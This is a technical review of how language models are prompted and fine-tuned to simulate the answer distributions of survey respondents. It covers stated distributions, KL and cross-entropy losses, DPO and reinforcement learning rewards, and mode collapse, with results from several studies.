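Ziaei tested stated distributions on GPT-4o with 2,130 World Values Survey answers and profiles of individual respondents from 12 countries. In one condition, the model answered as the respondent at a temperature of 0. In another, at a temperature of 1, the prompt told it to give the answer of one randomly drawn person who fits the profile, not the most typical or acceptable one. In the last, the model stated a probability for every point on the scale, and a program used these probabilities to draw one answer for each respondent.

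| | Plain answer | Random person | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion ratio: importance of family | 0.00 | 0.10 | 2.02 |
| Dispersion ratio: men as better political leaders | 1.08 | 0.94 | 1.36 |
| Dispersion ratio: confidence in religious institutions | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.46 |
| Dispersion ratio: confidence in the government | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| Dispersion ratio: whether homosexuality is justifiable | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.13 |
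| Dispersion ratio: whether wife-beating is justifiable | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| Dispersion ratio: all questions | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy for individuals | 51.2% | 45.2% | 39.5% |

The result was most striking for the question about wife-beating, where GPT-4o had given the same answer for everyone but the distributions it stated had almost exactly the human spread. So the model can represent that some people consider wife-beating justifiable, even though it never gives that answer when it plays a respondent. Telling it to answer as a random person recovered only about a third of the spread.

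Accuracy across all six questions fell by 12 percentage points. Some loss is unavoidable when a researcher draws answers according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Suppose 70% of the people who fit a profile say yes. Always guessing yes is right 70% of the time. Drawing yes with a probability of 0.7 gives the simulated group exactly the right shares, but it is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), a loss of 12 points.

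Other results are stronger evidence against the method. The overall spread went from much too small to a third too large. Nearly everyone in the survey considers family important, yet the stated distributions gave that question twice the human spread. The Wasserstein distance fell by only 0.06, and random answers can also bring a caricature closer to the human answers. Ziaei did not compare the stated distributions with a matched amount of noise, so it is unclear how much of the new variety is real. The wife-beating question may be an exception, since at least the spread is right there.

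When a study has several questions, drawing each answer separately also loses the consistency of a real person's answers. A simulated respondent who draws a trusting answer to one question is no more likely to draw one for the next. Researchers could instead have the model give probabilities for whole sets of answers, but the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 15,625 for six questions with five options each.

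### Stereotypes in the stated numbers

A distribution can have a realistic spread and still be stereotyped. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men support a policy, and a model gives figures of 80% for women and 20% for men. If the population is half women and half men, total support is 50% in both cases, so a test on the whole population would find no error, even though the model has exaggerated the difference between women and men from 10 percentage points to 60.

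The opinion tests described here can't rule this out. Jang and colleagues' descriptive prompt named no group, so its error of 0.22 applies to the American public as a whole. Ziaei used individual profiles and reports the spread and distance of the stated distributions, but not whether they exaggerate the differences between countries. Lee and colleagues come closer by comparing estimated and real percentages for particular groups, but an average error per group doesn't show whether the model exaggerates the differences between groups. Dividing the stated differences by the human ones would show this.

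Asking a model what percentage of blind people hold an opinion also risks misportrayal, because it asks for a claim about blind people rather than one a blind person would make. A persona prompt at least asks the model to write as a member of the group would, even if the model often fails. But text about groups includes survey reports, which are based on members' own answers, so stated distributions may be fairly accurate for questions that pollsters have often asked and broken down by group. On a new question, the model has no published percentages to draw on, and its numbers are more likely to reflect whatever it associates with the group's name.

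## Fine-tuning on the answer distributions of groups

Researchers who have survey results for a group can train a model on them instead of relying on what it already associates with the group's name. In *distribution-matching fine-tuning*, they adjust the model until its probability for each answer matches the share of the group that gave that answer. This training can change which answer is most likely, and can do so differently for each group, whereas raising the temperature only brings the probabilities closer together.

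### The training item and the loss

A training item consists of a group, a question and the share of the group that chose each answer. In one example from *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025), the group is people in the Southern United States, and the question is how likely a woman is to lose a promotion to a man who is no better qualified. The prompt contains the respondent's region, the question and the answer options, labelled A to E. Training changes the model slightly to bring its probability for each letter closer to the survey share for that answer, and repeats this for thousands of other items.

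The comparison has to produce a single number, the *loss*, which training makes as small as possible. Suh and colleagues use the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

forward KL = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of people who gave answer a, q(a) is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all answers. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Reverse KL swaps p and q. It is still zero for a perfect match, but mistakes affect it differently.

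In a hypothetical example, 60% of a group answer yes and 40% answer no, but the model assigns probabilities of 0.99 to yes and 0.01 to no.

forward KL = 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.01) = −0.30 + 1.48 = 1.18

reverse KL = 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.6) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.4) = 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46

The forward loss is high because the model almost never answers "no", while 40% of people did. This loss weights each answer by the share of people who gave it, so "no" has a weight of 0.4. The reverse loss weights each answer by the model's own probability, so "no" has almost no weight. The table shows both losses for other models of the same group.

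| Model's probability for "no" (human share: 40%) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 0.01% | 3.01 | 0.51 |

The direction of the KL divergence makes little difference when the model is nearly right. It matters most for post-trained models, which often start with almost all their probability on one answer. As the model's probability for the minority answer approaches zero, the forward loss grows without limit, while the reverse loss never exceeds 0.51. However, forward KL penalizes the model only lightly for giving answers that real people don't. A model that can't match the shares exactly therefore tends to spread its answers too widely under a forward loss and too narrowly under a reverse one.

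### Does cross-entropy make groups uniform?

The formula for cross-entropy offers a way to check Wang and colleagues' claim that it causes flattening. This loss, also known as log loss, scores one answer at a time. If a respondent chose answer a, the loss is −ln q(a), which is small if the model considered that answer likely. Averaged over everyone in the group, it comes to:

average log loss = entropy of the human answers + forward KL

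The entropy, −Σ p(a) × ln p(a), measures how much people disagree. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can reduce the average loss only by reducing forward KL. Training on single answers therefore has the same best possible model as training on shares, one that gives every answer the probability it has among real people who fit the prompt. In the example, the entropy is 0.67. A model that says yes 99% of the time has an average loss of 0.67 + 1.18 = 1.85, and one that says yes 60% of the time, as people do, has a loss of 0.67.

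Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a base model from 2023, on the same survey data in three forms. The first gave the exact share of each answer to an item, the second turned each item into 100 single answers in the same proportions, and the third kept only the most popular answer. On test questions, the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.106 with exact shares, 0.107 with single answers and 0.163 with the most popular answer, compared with 0.173 before fine-tuning. Single answers therefore worked almost as well as exact shares, but leaving out the minority's answers removed most of the benefit.

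If cross-entropy isn't the cause, models must lose the spread of opinion in other ways. Preference training favors replies that people rate highly, and those replies need not vary as much as human opinions do. Training text that seldom links opinions to their authors' identities gives a model little information about a group's opinions, whatever the loss function. Even a perfect model will also give the same answer to a question every time if the most likely answer is always chosen.

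Reaching the ideal solution also requires enough data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied what happens with less. They measure variety by *collision probability*, the chance that two answers drawn from the same group are the same. For a group that splits 60 to 40, it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. For the model that says yes 99% of the time, it is 0.98, or 1.9 times the group's. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much. They prove that the difference between the model's and the group's collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of forward KL, so a forward KL of 0.01 guarantees a difference of at most 0.1.

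Fine-tuning on little data can leave a model's answers either less varied or more varied than the real group's. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a question, and half of all training runs produce a model that splits 80 to 20, while the other half produce one that splits 40 to 60. The average across models is correct, but two answers from the same model match 60% of the time on average, compared with 52% for two answers from the real group. Random error in training therefore reduces variety on average. However, a model that starts out too varied may still be too varied after a little training.

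Skobelev and colleagues then trained four small post-trained models, including two from 2026, on individual answers to three large surveys. Before training, the typical collision ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the models and close to 1 for the fourth, Qwen3.5 2B. A little training made Qwen3.5 2B worse, at one point raising its ratio on the General Social Survey to 2.2. After training on about 3,000 answers, all four models were within 10% of the human figure on all three surveys.

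The answer distributions also moved closer to the human ones, which a collision ratio of 1, like a dispersion ratio of 1, doesn't guarantee. For a typical group and question, the share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution fell from 32–76% to 6–11%. That comparison includes the people whose answers the models learned from. For people whose answers the researchers had not used at all, the final share was 19–28%, but some of these comparisons involve as few as five people, so much of the remaining distance may be sampling noise. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work that treats low variety as an inherent limit of language models, and their results are good evidence against that view, at least for multiple-choice questions.

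### SubPOP

The largest test of distribution-matching fine-tuning on American groups uses SubPOP, a dataset that Suh and colleagues built from 3,362 survey questions. It contains about 70,000 group-question pairs, each with the group's answers. Each of the 22 groups is defined by a single trait, such as region, income, race, party or religion.

The researchers trained four base models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, and Llama 3 70B, from 2024. They tested the models on about 500 questions from other surveys of the same panel, which earlier researchers had selected because groups disagree on them. They also tested the models on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

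They compared the trained models with several alternatives. Three were prompts that described the group in different ways, and the table shows the best of the three. Another prompt added the group's real answers to five similar questions. The figures are average Wasserstein distances from the human answers.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: best simple prompt | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
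| Pew: prompt with five examples | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| Pew: after fine-tuning | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| General Social Survey: best simple prompt | 0.206 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey: after fine-tuning | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

On the Pew questions, prompting Llama 2 7B was hardly better than giving every answer the same probability, which has a distance of 0.178. Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32% to 40%, depending on the model. (The paper's summary gives a reduction of up to 46%, which is more than the results in its table support.) After training, the smallest model did better than a prompted model with ten times as many parameters. But even the best trained model's distance was three times the human resampling floor of 0.031.

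The last alternative, Modular Pluralism (2024), shows why it matters what a model learns to match. It uses six models trained on text from different communities. Each model comments on the question, and another model picks the comment that best fits the group and uses it to answer. This reduced errors in predicting a group's most popular answer from 73% to 56%, but the method's Wasserstein distance was 0.285, much worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

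Fine-tuning can also undo much of the damage from post-training. The chat version of Llama 2 7B started at 0.308 because it put most of its probability on a single letter. After training it reached 0.109, close to the base version's 0.106. On the General Social Survey, it reached only 0.148, compared with 0.121 for the base version. A base model therefore still appears to be the better starting point for a survey from a new source.

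Suh and colleagues did not use a matched-noise baseline to test whether the models had simply learned to spread their answers more evenly, but they did swap the group labels. They had the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B predict answers for one level of education and compared them with the real answers of every other level. Among real people, groups' answers differ more the further apart the groups are in education. The fine-tuned model's predictions followed the same pattern, while the original model's did not. Random answers could not have produced this pattern, and training had covered only two of the six levels, so the model must have learned something about how education relates to opinion.

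The improvement carried over to new topics, though less fully to some. On a survey about guns, a topic none of the training surveys focused on, the distance fell by 24% to 30% for the three smaller models, compared with 37% to 40% over all the Pew test questions. For groups outside the training data, which included every age group, training Llama 2 7B closed an average of 43% of the gap between the prompted model and the human floor, compared with 47% for groups in the training data.

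More training data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training set produced 72% to 78% of the improvement. Suh and colleagues extend the trend to estimate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral 7B to a distance of about 0.07, still more than twice the human floor.

### How much of the gain depends on the group

A model can come closer to a group's answers by learning what that group thinks or by learning how people in general answer surveys. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models with the same forward loss on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries, then tested them on other questions and on other countries. To help separate the two explanations, they also ran a control in which they replaced the country in each test prompt with a random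 one but still compared the predictions with the original country's answers.

The table shows the results for four of the models. The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so a score of 1 means the predicted and real distributions are identical.

| | Prompt only | Fine-tuned, wrong country | Fine-tuned, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 |
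| Llama 3 8B, post-trained version | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 |

When the prompt names the wrong country, the last three models keep most of their improvement, and all seven keep between about half and nine tenths of it. As Cao and colleagues emphasize, the wrong country lowered the fine-tuned models' scores more than the original models' scores, which suggests that training made them more sensitive to the country. But the reduction is small. The scores in their table fall by only 2% to 5%, although their text gives the reduction as 16.7%.

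Some of the gain that remains when the right country is swapped for a random one is legitimate, because the two countries may have similar opinions. But a large part of the gain evidently comes from learning typical human answer patterns, such as how many people choose the middle of a scale. This brings the simulated answers closer to those of real people without making the model much better at telling Kenyans from Germans. The predictions also varied less from country to country than the real answers did, both before and after fine-tuning. In the post-trained Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning made the predictions for different countries even more alike, although it improved their accuracy.

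The post-trained Llama 3 8B handled new countries better than new questions. It scored 0.88 on familiar questions for African countries absent from its training data, but 0.78 on new questions for familiar countries. This is a problem for survey research, because researchers usually run simulations to study questions that nobody has asked before. The model's score did improve on questions from a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, from about 0.62 to 0.76.

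Training on a few badly simulated groups can also shift the error to others. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, simulated 63 personas from the United States, Poland and China, each with a country, sex, age group and level of education. They then trained each of three models on the five personas for which its answers were furthest from the World Values Survey. The training took less than 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. For Bielik 11B, a Polish model, it reduced the error by 16.8%, and all five personas improved. However, the personas that Bielik simulated worst were elderly Americans before the training and elderly Chinese people afterwards. A researcher who checked only the five trained personas would have missed this shift.

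### Doing better than the survey sample

A model fine-tuned on a survey is useful only if it does more than repeat the survey's results, which the researchers already have. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, therefore included the training sample as a baseline. They drew a sample of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents from each of five large European, Chinese and global surveys and used it to estimate how everyone in that survey had answered the same questions. They made a separate estimate for each combination of five or six traits, such as sex, age and political leaning, so many groups had only a few members in the sample.

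The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the full survey's answers. These surveys use longer answer scales, so the distances aren't comparable with those for SubPOP.

| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| Small sample, no model | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Fine-tuning on group shares | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution shift alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

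Ordinary distribution-matching fine-tuning was much more accurate than prompting, but it was only about 10% better than the sample itself with the Qwen models and slightly worse with Llama 3 8B. It came closer to the truth than the sample did for only 48% to 63% of groups, depending on the survey, so for many groups using the sample directly would have been more accurate.

This happens because a small group's shares are partly luck. If eight of ten sampled members say yes, the training target is 80%, even if the true figure is 60%. Huang and colleagues' own method, *distribution shift alignment*, adds a second stage to correct for this. It uses pairs of groups that differ in only one trait, such as city and country dwellers of the same age, sex and education. Suppose that across many such pairs, the city dwellers' answers on trust in the government are about one point lower, from the least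 trusting people to the most. For a city group with only ten respondents, the method lowers the model's prediction for the matching country group by one point and trains the model to give that answer for the city group. The estimated shift draws on many people's answers, so it is more reliable than the ten answers.

After this second stage, the model's predictions were closer to the truth than the sample was for 94% to 99% of the groups. Huang and colleagues estimate that it reduces the number of respondents a survey needs by 53% to 69%, although the benefit is marginal when the sample is large. They also tried it on Cao and colleagues' division of the World Values Survey, where it improved predictions more for new questions than for new populations. The formulas in their paper use reverse KL. This may matter less here than elsewhere, because the second stage starts from predictions already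 close to the sample's.

The method assumes that changing one trait shifts the answers by the same amount whatever a person's other traits are. This is often untrue of real groups. If age affects women's opinions more than men's, the method removes that difference by pulling the two effects together. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory depends on independent traits, but report that the method still works when traits are correlated. Their baselines did not include an ordinary regression without interaction terms, which makes much the same assumption and needs far less computation, so it is unclear how much the language model contributes to these gains.

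### Small groups, old answers and single labels

Training on survey results works only for groups that surveys reach. Muslims made up 0.7% of respondents in one of the Pew surveys behind SubPOP, and Hindus 0.9%. After Llama 3 70B was fine-tuned, its distance was 0.144 for Muslims and 0.157 for Hindus, compared with 0.078 for people in the South. Much of this difference is due to noise in the human data, since the human floor is also far higher for Muslims and Hindus, at 0.089 and 0.079. But training also closed less of the remaining gap for them, and in the smallest model it closed about 38% for both, the lowest figure among all 22 groups. Suh and colleagues gave every group an equal number of training items, which kept large groups from dominating, but the items for small groups contain more random error.

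The data may leave out the groups that models portray worst. SubPOP's only gender groups are men and women, and it has no disability groups, so it has no group for nonbinary people or people with impaired vision. The tests on new groups don't include them either. For people whose race Pew lists as "other", training closed only 28% of the gap. Suh and colleagues suspect that a group with such varied backgrounds is hard to infer from the four races in the training data.

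Survey answers also go out of date. SubPOP's training questions cover coronavirus vaccines, the 2020 election and the first months of the Biden administration. Most of the Pew test surveys are older than the training surveys, and the General Social Survey data are from 2022, within the same period as the training surveys. So neither test requires the model to predict opinions from after its training data, which a researcher would need it to do in place of a new survey. Suh and colleagues list changing opinions as an open question.

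Even with current data and large groups, this kind of training teaches the model only how a group's answers are distributed. For each question, the model learns one set of answer shares for a label such as "Hispanic" and draws every simulated Hispanic person's answer from it at random. If 40% of the group say no, about 40% of the simulated members will too, but the model hasn't learned which members would say no. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Hu and Collier in which traits such as age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the variation in most subjective judgments. Combining traits would describe people better but leave fewer respondents in each group to learn from. Suh and colleagues trained on only one trait at a time. Matching the shares for each question separately also doesn't ensure that a simulated person's answers fit together, or that the model will write less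 stereotyped text in response to open-ended questions.

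## Fine-tuning on individual answers and its cost in variety

Researchers who have the original survey records can train a model on individual people's answers instead of the answer shares of groups. Each training example contains one respondent's profile (such as age, sex, income, religion and party), a question, and that person's answer. Few respondents share a whole profile, so the model has to learn from thousands of other people how each trait relates to the answer.

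### Three ways to train on one person's answer

*Supervised fine-tuning* raises the probability of the answer the respondent gave. It uses log loss on single answers, so in principle it should not reduce variety, as long as the researcher samples answers from the model's probabilities.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, adapted it to surveys by pairing contrasting respondents. If a conservative man of 42 answered 6 and a randomly chosen person with a different profile answered 2, the model learns to prefer 6 to 2 for the man's profile. The loss for each pair is:

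loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(q(a) / q₀(a)) − ln(q(b) / q₀(b))])

Here, a is the preferred answer and b is the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer the probability q, and a frozen copy of the starting model gives it q₀. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answer, often after writing out some reasoning, and a program scores it. The score, or reward, might be 1 if the answer matches the respondent's and 0 if it doesn't. The studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model answer the same prompt several times, then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

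### What 2.9 million answers from experiments add

Kolluri and colleagues assembled 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American social science experiments. In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read different texts, called conditions, then ask them all the same question. The team trained two post-trained models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

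The table shows the results for Qwen. Accuracy here is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit.

| | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| Qwen, prompt only | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen, prompted to reason first | 72.7% | 0.166 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen, DPO | 74.0% | 0.181 |
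| Uniform guessing | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Resampled human answers | – | 0.125 |

The paper's best-known result is that fine-tuning Qwen improved its agreement with human answer distributions by 26%. The fine-tuned model's gain over GPT-4o was 13%. Before fine-tuning, Qwen's answers were no closer to people's than uniform guessing. This was the post-trained version of Qwen, although the paper calls it a "base model". Prompting it to reason before answering reduced the distance between its answers and people's to 0.166, and fine-tuning improved on that by only 9%.

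Supervised fine-tuning improved the distribution of answers but lowered accuracy, while DPO raised accuracy and improved the distribution less. Kolluri and colleagues explain this conflict using an example of ten men of the same age, of whom five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. A model that samples answers in exactly these proportions scores 54% on their accuracy measure, while one that always answers 1 scores 60%, although only two of the men did.

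Supervised fine-tuning also preserved the overall spread of answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.192 for people's answers, 0.195 for the fine-tuned Llama's (a dispersion ratio of 1.02) and 0.154 for GPT-4o's (a ratio of 0.80). The researchers sampled Llama's answers at a temperature of 0.6, which makes them less varied than sampling from the model's own probabilities would, so added randomness doesn't explain the result. But these figures pool all the answers, so differences between groups could still be exaggerated.

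The benefit of fine-tuning varied across groups. Fine-tuning Llama reduced the distance by 32% for Hispanic participants, but by only 9% for people who lean Democratic and 11% for those who call themselves very liberal.

The gains were much larger when the model was trained on part of the same experiment. After supervised training on three quarters of the conditions, Llama's distance on the remaining ones was 0.077, compared with 0.219 before training and 0.090 for resampled human answers. However, this training data included other people's answers to the same questions. If a text hardly changes people's answers, copying the answers from another condition would do almost as well, and the study does not include that baseline.

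### Accuracy and spread in the World Values Survey

Ziaei examined how training on individual answers affects the variety of opinion within countries, using World Values Survey data from 12 countries. A profile of about 60 words gave each respondent's age, sex, country, religion, levels of trust and social activity, and position on two scales of cultural values. The training set had 100,000 answers to 15 questions, or 50,000 answers for reinforcement learning. The test set had 10,000 pairs of a respondent and a question, using six other questions on subjects such as family, government and homosexuality.

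The study tested eleven models without survey training and five more with it. The main runs used *greedy decoding* (a temperature of 0), so each model always gave its most likely answer. Accuracy is the share of exact matches. Tulu 3 70B is a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B whose developers published the model at each stage of training.

| | Accuracy | Dispersion ratio | Wasserstein distance |
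|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3 70B after instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Tulu 3 70B after general DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3 70B after general DPO and survey DPO | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, no survey training | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, supervised fine-tuning | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, DPO | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
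| Qwen 3.5 9B, reward for accuracy | 38.6% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, reward for common answers | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.84 |

Instruction tuning removed about half the spread in answers and improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Survey training with DPO then raised accuracy by eight points and reduced the spread further. The best accuracy, 57.9%, is modest, because always giving each question's most common answer would score 52.6%. The base model's answers varied too much, but their distance from people's answers was the lowest in the comparison, slightly lower than that of the most accurate fine-tuned model.

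Tulu's loss of spread was worst outside the West. After survey training, its dispersion ratio was between 0.70 and 0.87 for Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, but 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria. Yet its accuracy was 67% for Ethiopia and 54% for Britain, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have trusted the Ethiopian simulation more. The gap between regions was absent in the base model and appeared with instruction tuning, when the average ratio fell to 0.81 for the five Western countries and 0.43 for the others. Qwen showed hardly any gap at any stage, so the starting model also matters.

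The survey-trained Tulu also gave the same answer for every respondent on the question about wife-beating. Ziaei suggests that DPO reinforced the socially desirable answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also did this without any survey training. Qwen had a dispersion ratio of 1.02 on this question after the same kind of DPO.

### How much of the loss comes from decoding

A model trained with squared error learns the average answer for each profile, and averages vary less than people do. Ziaei argues that this also happens with log loss, but log loss favors a model that reproduces the full distribution of answers. Suppose 60% of the people with a certain profile answer 1 and 40% answer 5. The best prediction under squared error is 2.6, which nobody answered, while the best model under log loss assigns a 60% probability to 1 and 40% to 5. Greedy decoding makes even this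 model always answer 1.

The ratio of 0.68 for the supervised Qwen may therefore partly reflect how Ziaei obtained the answers. Ziaei tested higher temperatures only on the two models trained with DPO, so that check can't settle the question. Kolluri and colleagues drew answers at random after supervised training and found a spread close to that of human answers. Skobelev and colleagues also trained on individual answers, and the variety they measured was within 10% of the human figure.

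Greedy decoding can also hide differences that a model predicts between profiles. If 60% of people with one profile and 90% with another answer 1, greedy decoding gives 1 for both, even when the model's probabilities match those percentages. This complicates another of Ziaei's arguments. A simulation that gave everyone the average answer for their profile would have a dispersion ratio of about 0.31 in Nigeria, and Ziaei concludes from Tulu's ratio of only 0.11 that the model ignored differences that the profiles contain. The conclusion is still plausible for Tulu, because sampling at a temperature of 1 raised its average ratio outside the West only from 0.33 to 0.34, so its probabilities must have been concentrated on single answers.

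DPO can cause this concentration. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain profile say yes and 40% say no. In 60% of the training pairs for that profile, yes is the preferred answer, and in the rest it is no. The DPO loss is then lowest when:

q(yes) / q(no) = [q₀(yes) / q₀(no)] × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

Ziaei set β to 0.05, which makes the exponent 20, and 1.5 to the power of 20 is about 3,300. A model that began with even odds would end up saying yes 99.97% of the time. If β were 1, it would say yes 60% of the time, like the real respondents. A real training run may stop well short of this end point, but training pushes the model towards a single answer from the start. That push would also explain why, in Kolluri and colleagues' study, DPO did better than supervised training on accuracy but worse on distributions.

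### Why rewarding common answers fails

Neither of Ziaei's two rewards for reinforcement learning restored the spread of answers. One gave 1 for an exact match and penalized larger errors more heavily, and it barely changed the model. The other rewarded each answer according to how common it was among respondents in the same country. With this reward, the dispersion ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

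For example, if 60% of people say yes, 40% say no, and the reward for an answer equals its share, a model that always says yes gets an average reward of 0.60. A model that matches the human shares gets 0.6 for the 60% of its answers that are yes and 0.4 for the 40% that are no, an average of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Every further shift towards yes increases the average reward, so this reward does not hold the model at 60%. Ziaei divided each share by the largest one, which changes the two averages to 1 and 0.87 but still favours the model that always says yes.

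Rewarding exact matches has the same flaw. A "yes" matches 60% of the respondents, so it also earns 0.60 on average. Unlike exact matching, Ziaei's reward for common answers used shares calculated by country and ignored the rest of the profile, so it pushed everyone in a country towards the same answer.

GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this can't be relied on to preserve variety. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the distribution that is best under a reward R and a penalty of strength β:

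q(a) is proportional to q₀(a) × exp(R(a) / β)

Ziaei's penalty had a strength of 0.04, and in the example the rewards would be 1 for yes and 0.67 for no. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the distribution that maximizes reward minus penalty favors yes by about 4,200 to 1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that any fixed penalty of this kind fails to prevent collapse if the gap between the rewards is large enough. A stronger penalty would help only by keeping the model close to where it started, and a post-trained model has often lost much of its variety before this fine-tuning begins.

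### Rewards that stop at the human shares

The model can match the human distribution only if the reward for an answer falls as the model gives that answer more often. The reward can be the human share minus the model's current share, or the human share divided by the model's. The table shows the rewards in the same example when the model answers yes 99% of the time.

| Reward | For "yes" | For "no" | Share of "yes" where training settles |
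|---|---|---|---|
| Human share | 0.60 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Human share minus model's share | −0.39 | 0.39 | 60% |
| Human share divided by model's share | 0.61 | 40 | 60% |

A logarithmic reward also reproduces the human shares if the penalty stays in place. With a reward of β × ln(p(a) / q₀(a)), where p(a) is the human share, the formula above gives q(a) = p(a). Maximizing this reward with the penalty is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the human shares.

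*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the subtraction on Pew surveys with Qwen3 4B. Each prompt listed up to 12 traits of a real respondent. For each respondent and question, the program picked one group the respondent belonged to, such as Republicans, and compared the share of people in that group who gave each answer with a running average of the model's recent answers for the group. On ordered scales it compared cumulative shares, which reflect how far apart the answers are.

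They added this to an equally weighted reward for matching the individual's answer, so the model was still partly rewarded for favoring the majority. In the 60 to 40 example, the two rewards balance when the model says yes 70% of the time. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each set of answers, which can shift the balance further.

The table gives results for questions not in the training data, averaged over three training runs for each trained model. Divergence is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers. The last column is the correlation between how simulated groups deviate from the overall answers and how real groups do.

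| | Accuracy | Divergence | Group pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Distribution-matching fine-tuning | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Reward for accuracy | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.31 |
| Rewards for accuracy and distribution | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| Overall human shares for everyone | 51.3% | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Adding the distribution reward lowered the divergence by 14.6% on these new questions and by 34.5% on familiar questions answered by new respondents, with little change in accuracy. The group pattern also improved slightly, which would be unlikely if the answers were random. But a correlation measures only the direction of group differences, so simulated answers that tripled every difference could still score a perfect 1.

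Low divergence isn't enough, as the last row shows. Drawing everyone's answers from the overall human distribution gives an almost perfect score but removes all differences between groups. Distribution-matching fine-tuning also produces low divergence and almost no group pattern here, which may be due to how Ma and colleagues set it up. Their prompt gave the full profile, but the training target was the distribution for one randomly chosen group, so the model probably learned a blend of many groups. Suh and colleagues gave their models only the trait that defined the group, so their results may not share this problem. The comparison also covers only one small model and one survey panel.

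The division comes from Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning collapses because the more often a model gives an answer, the more chances training has to reinforce it. Dividing the reward by the answer's current probability cancels this advantage, and each answer's final probability becomes proportional to its reward.

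This method could suit individual survey data well. An exact-match reward already equals an answer's share on average, so dividing it by the model's probability of giving that answer should in theory reproduce the shares among people with the same profile, without anyone calculating them. In practice, the program estimates those probabilities from a few answers to each prompt. If the model says "no" 1% of the time, a set of eight answers has only an 8% chance of including a "no" that training could reinforce. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a grid puzzle, a hypothesis-generation benchmark and molecule design, but not on surveys.

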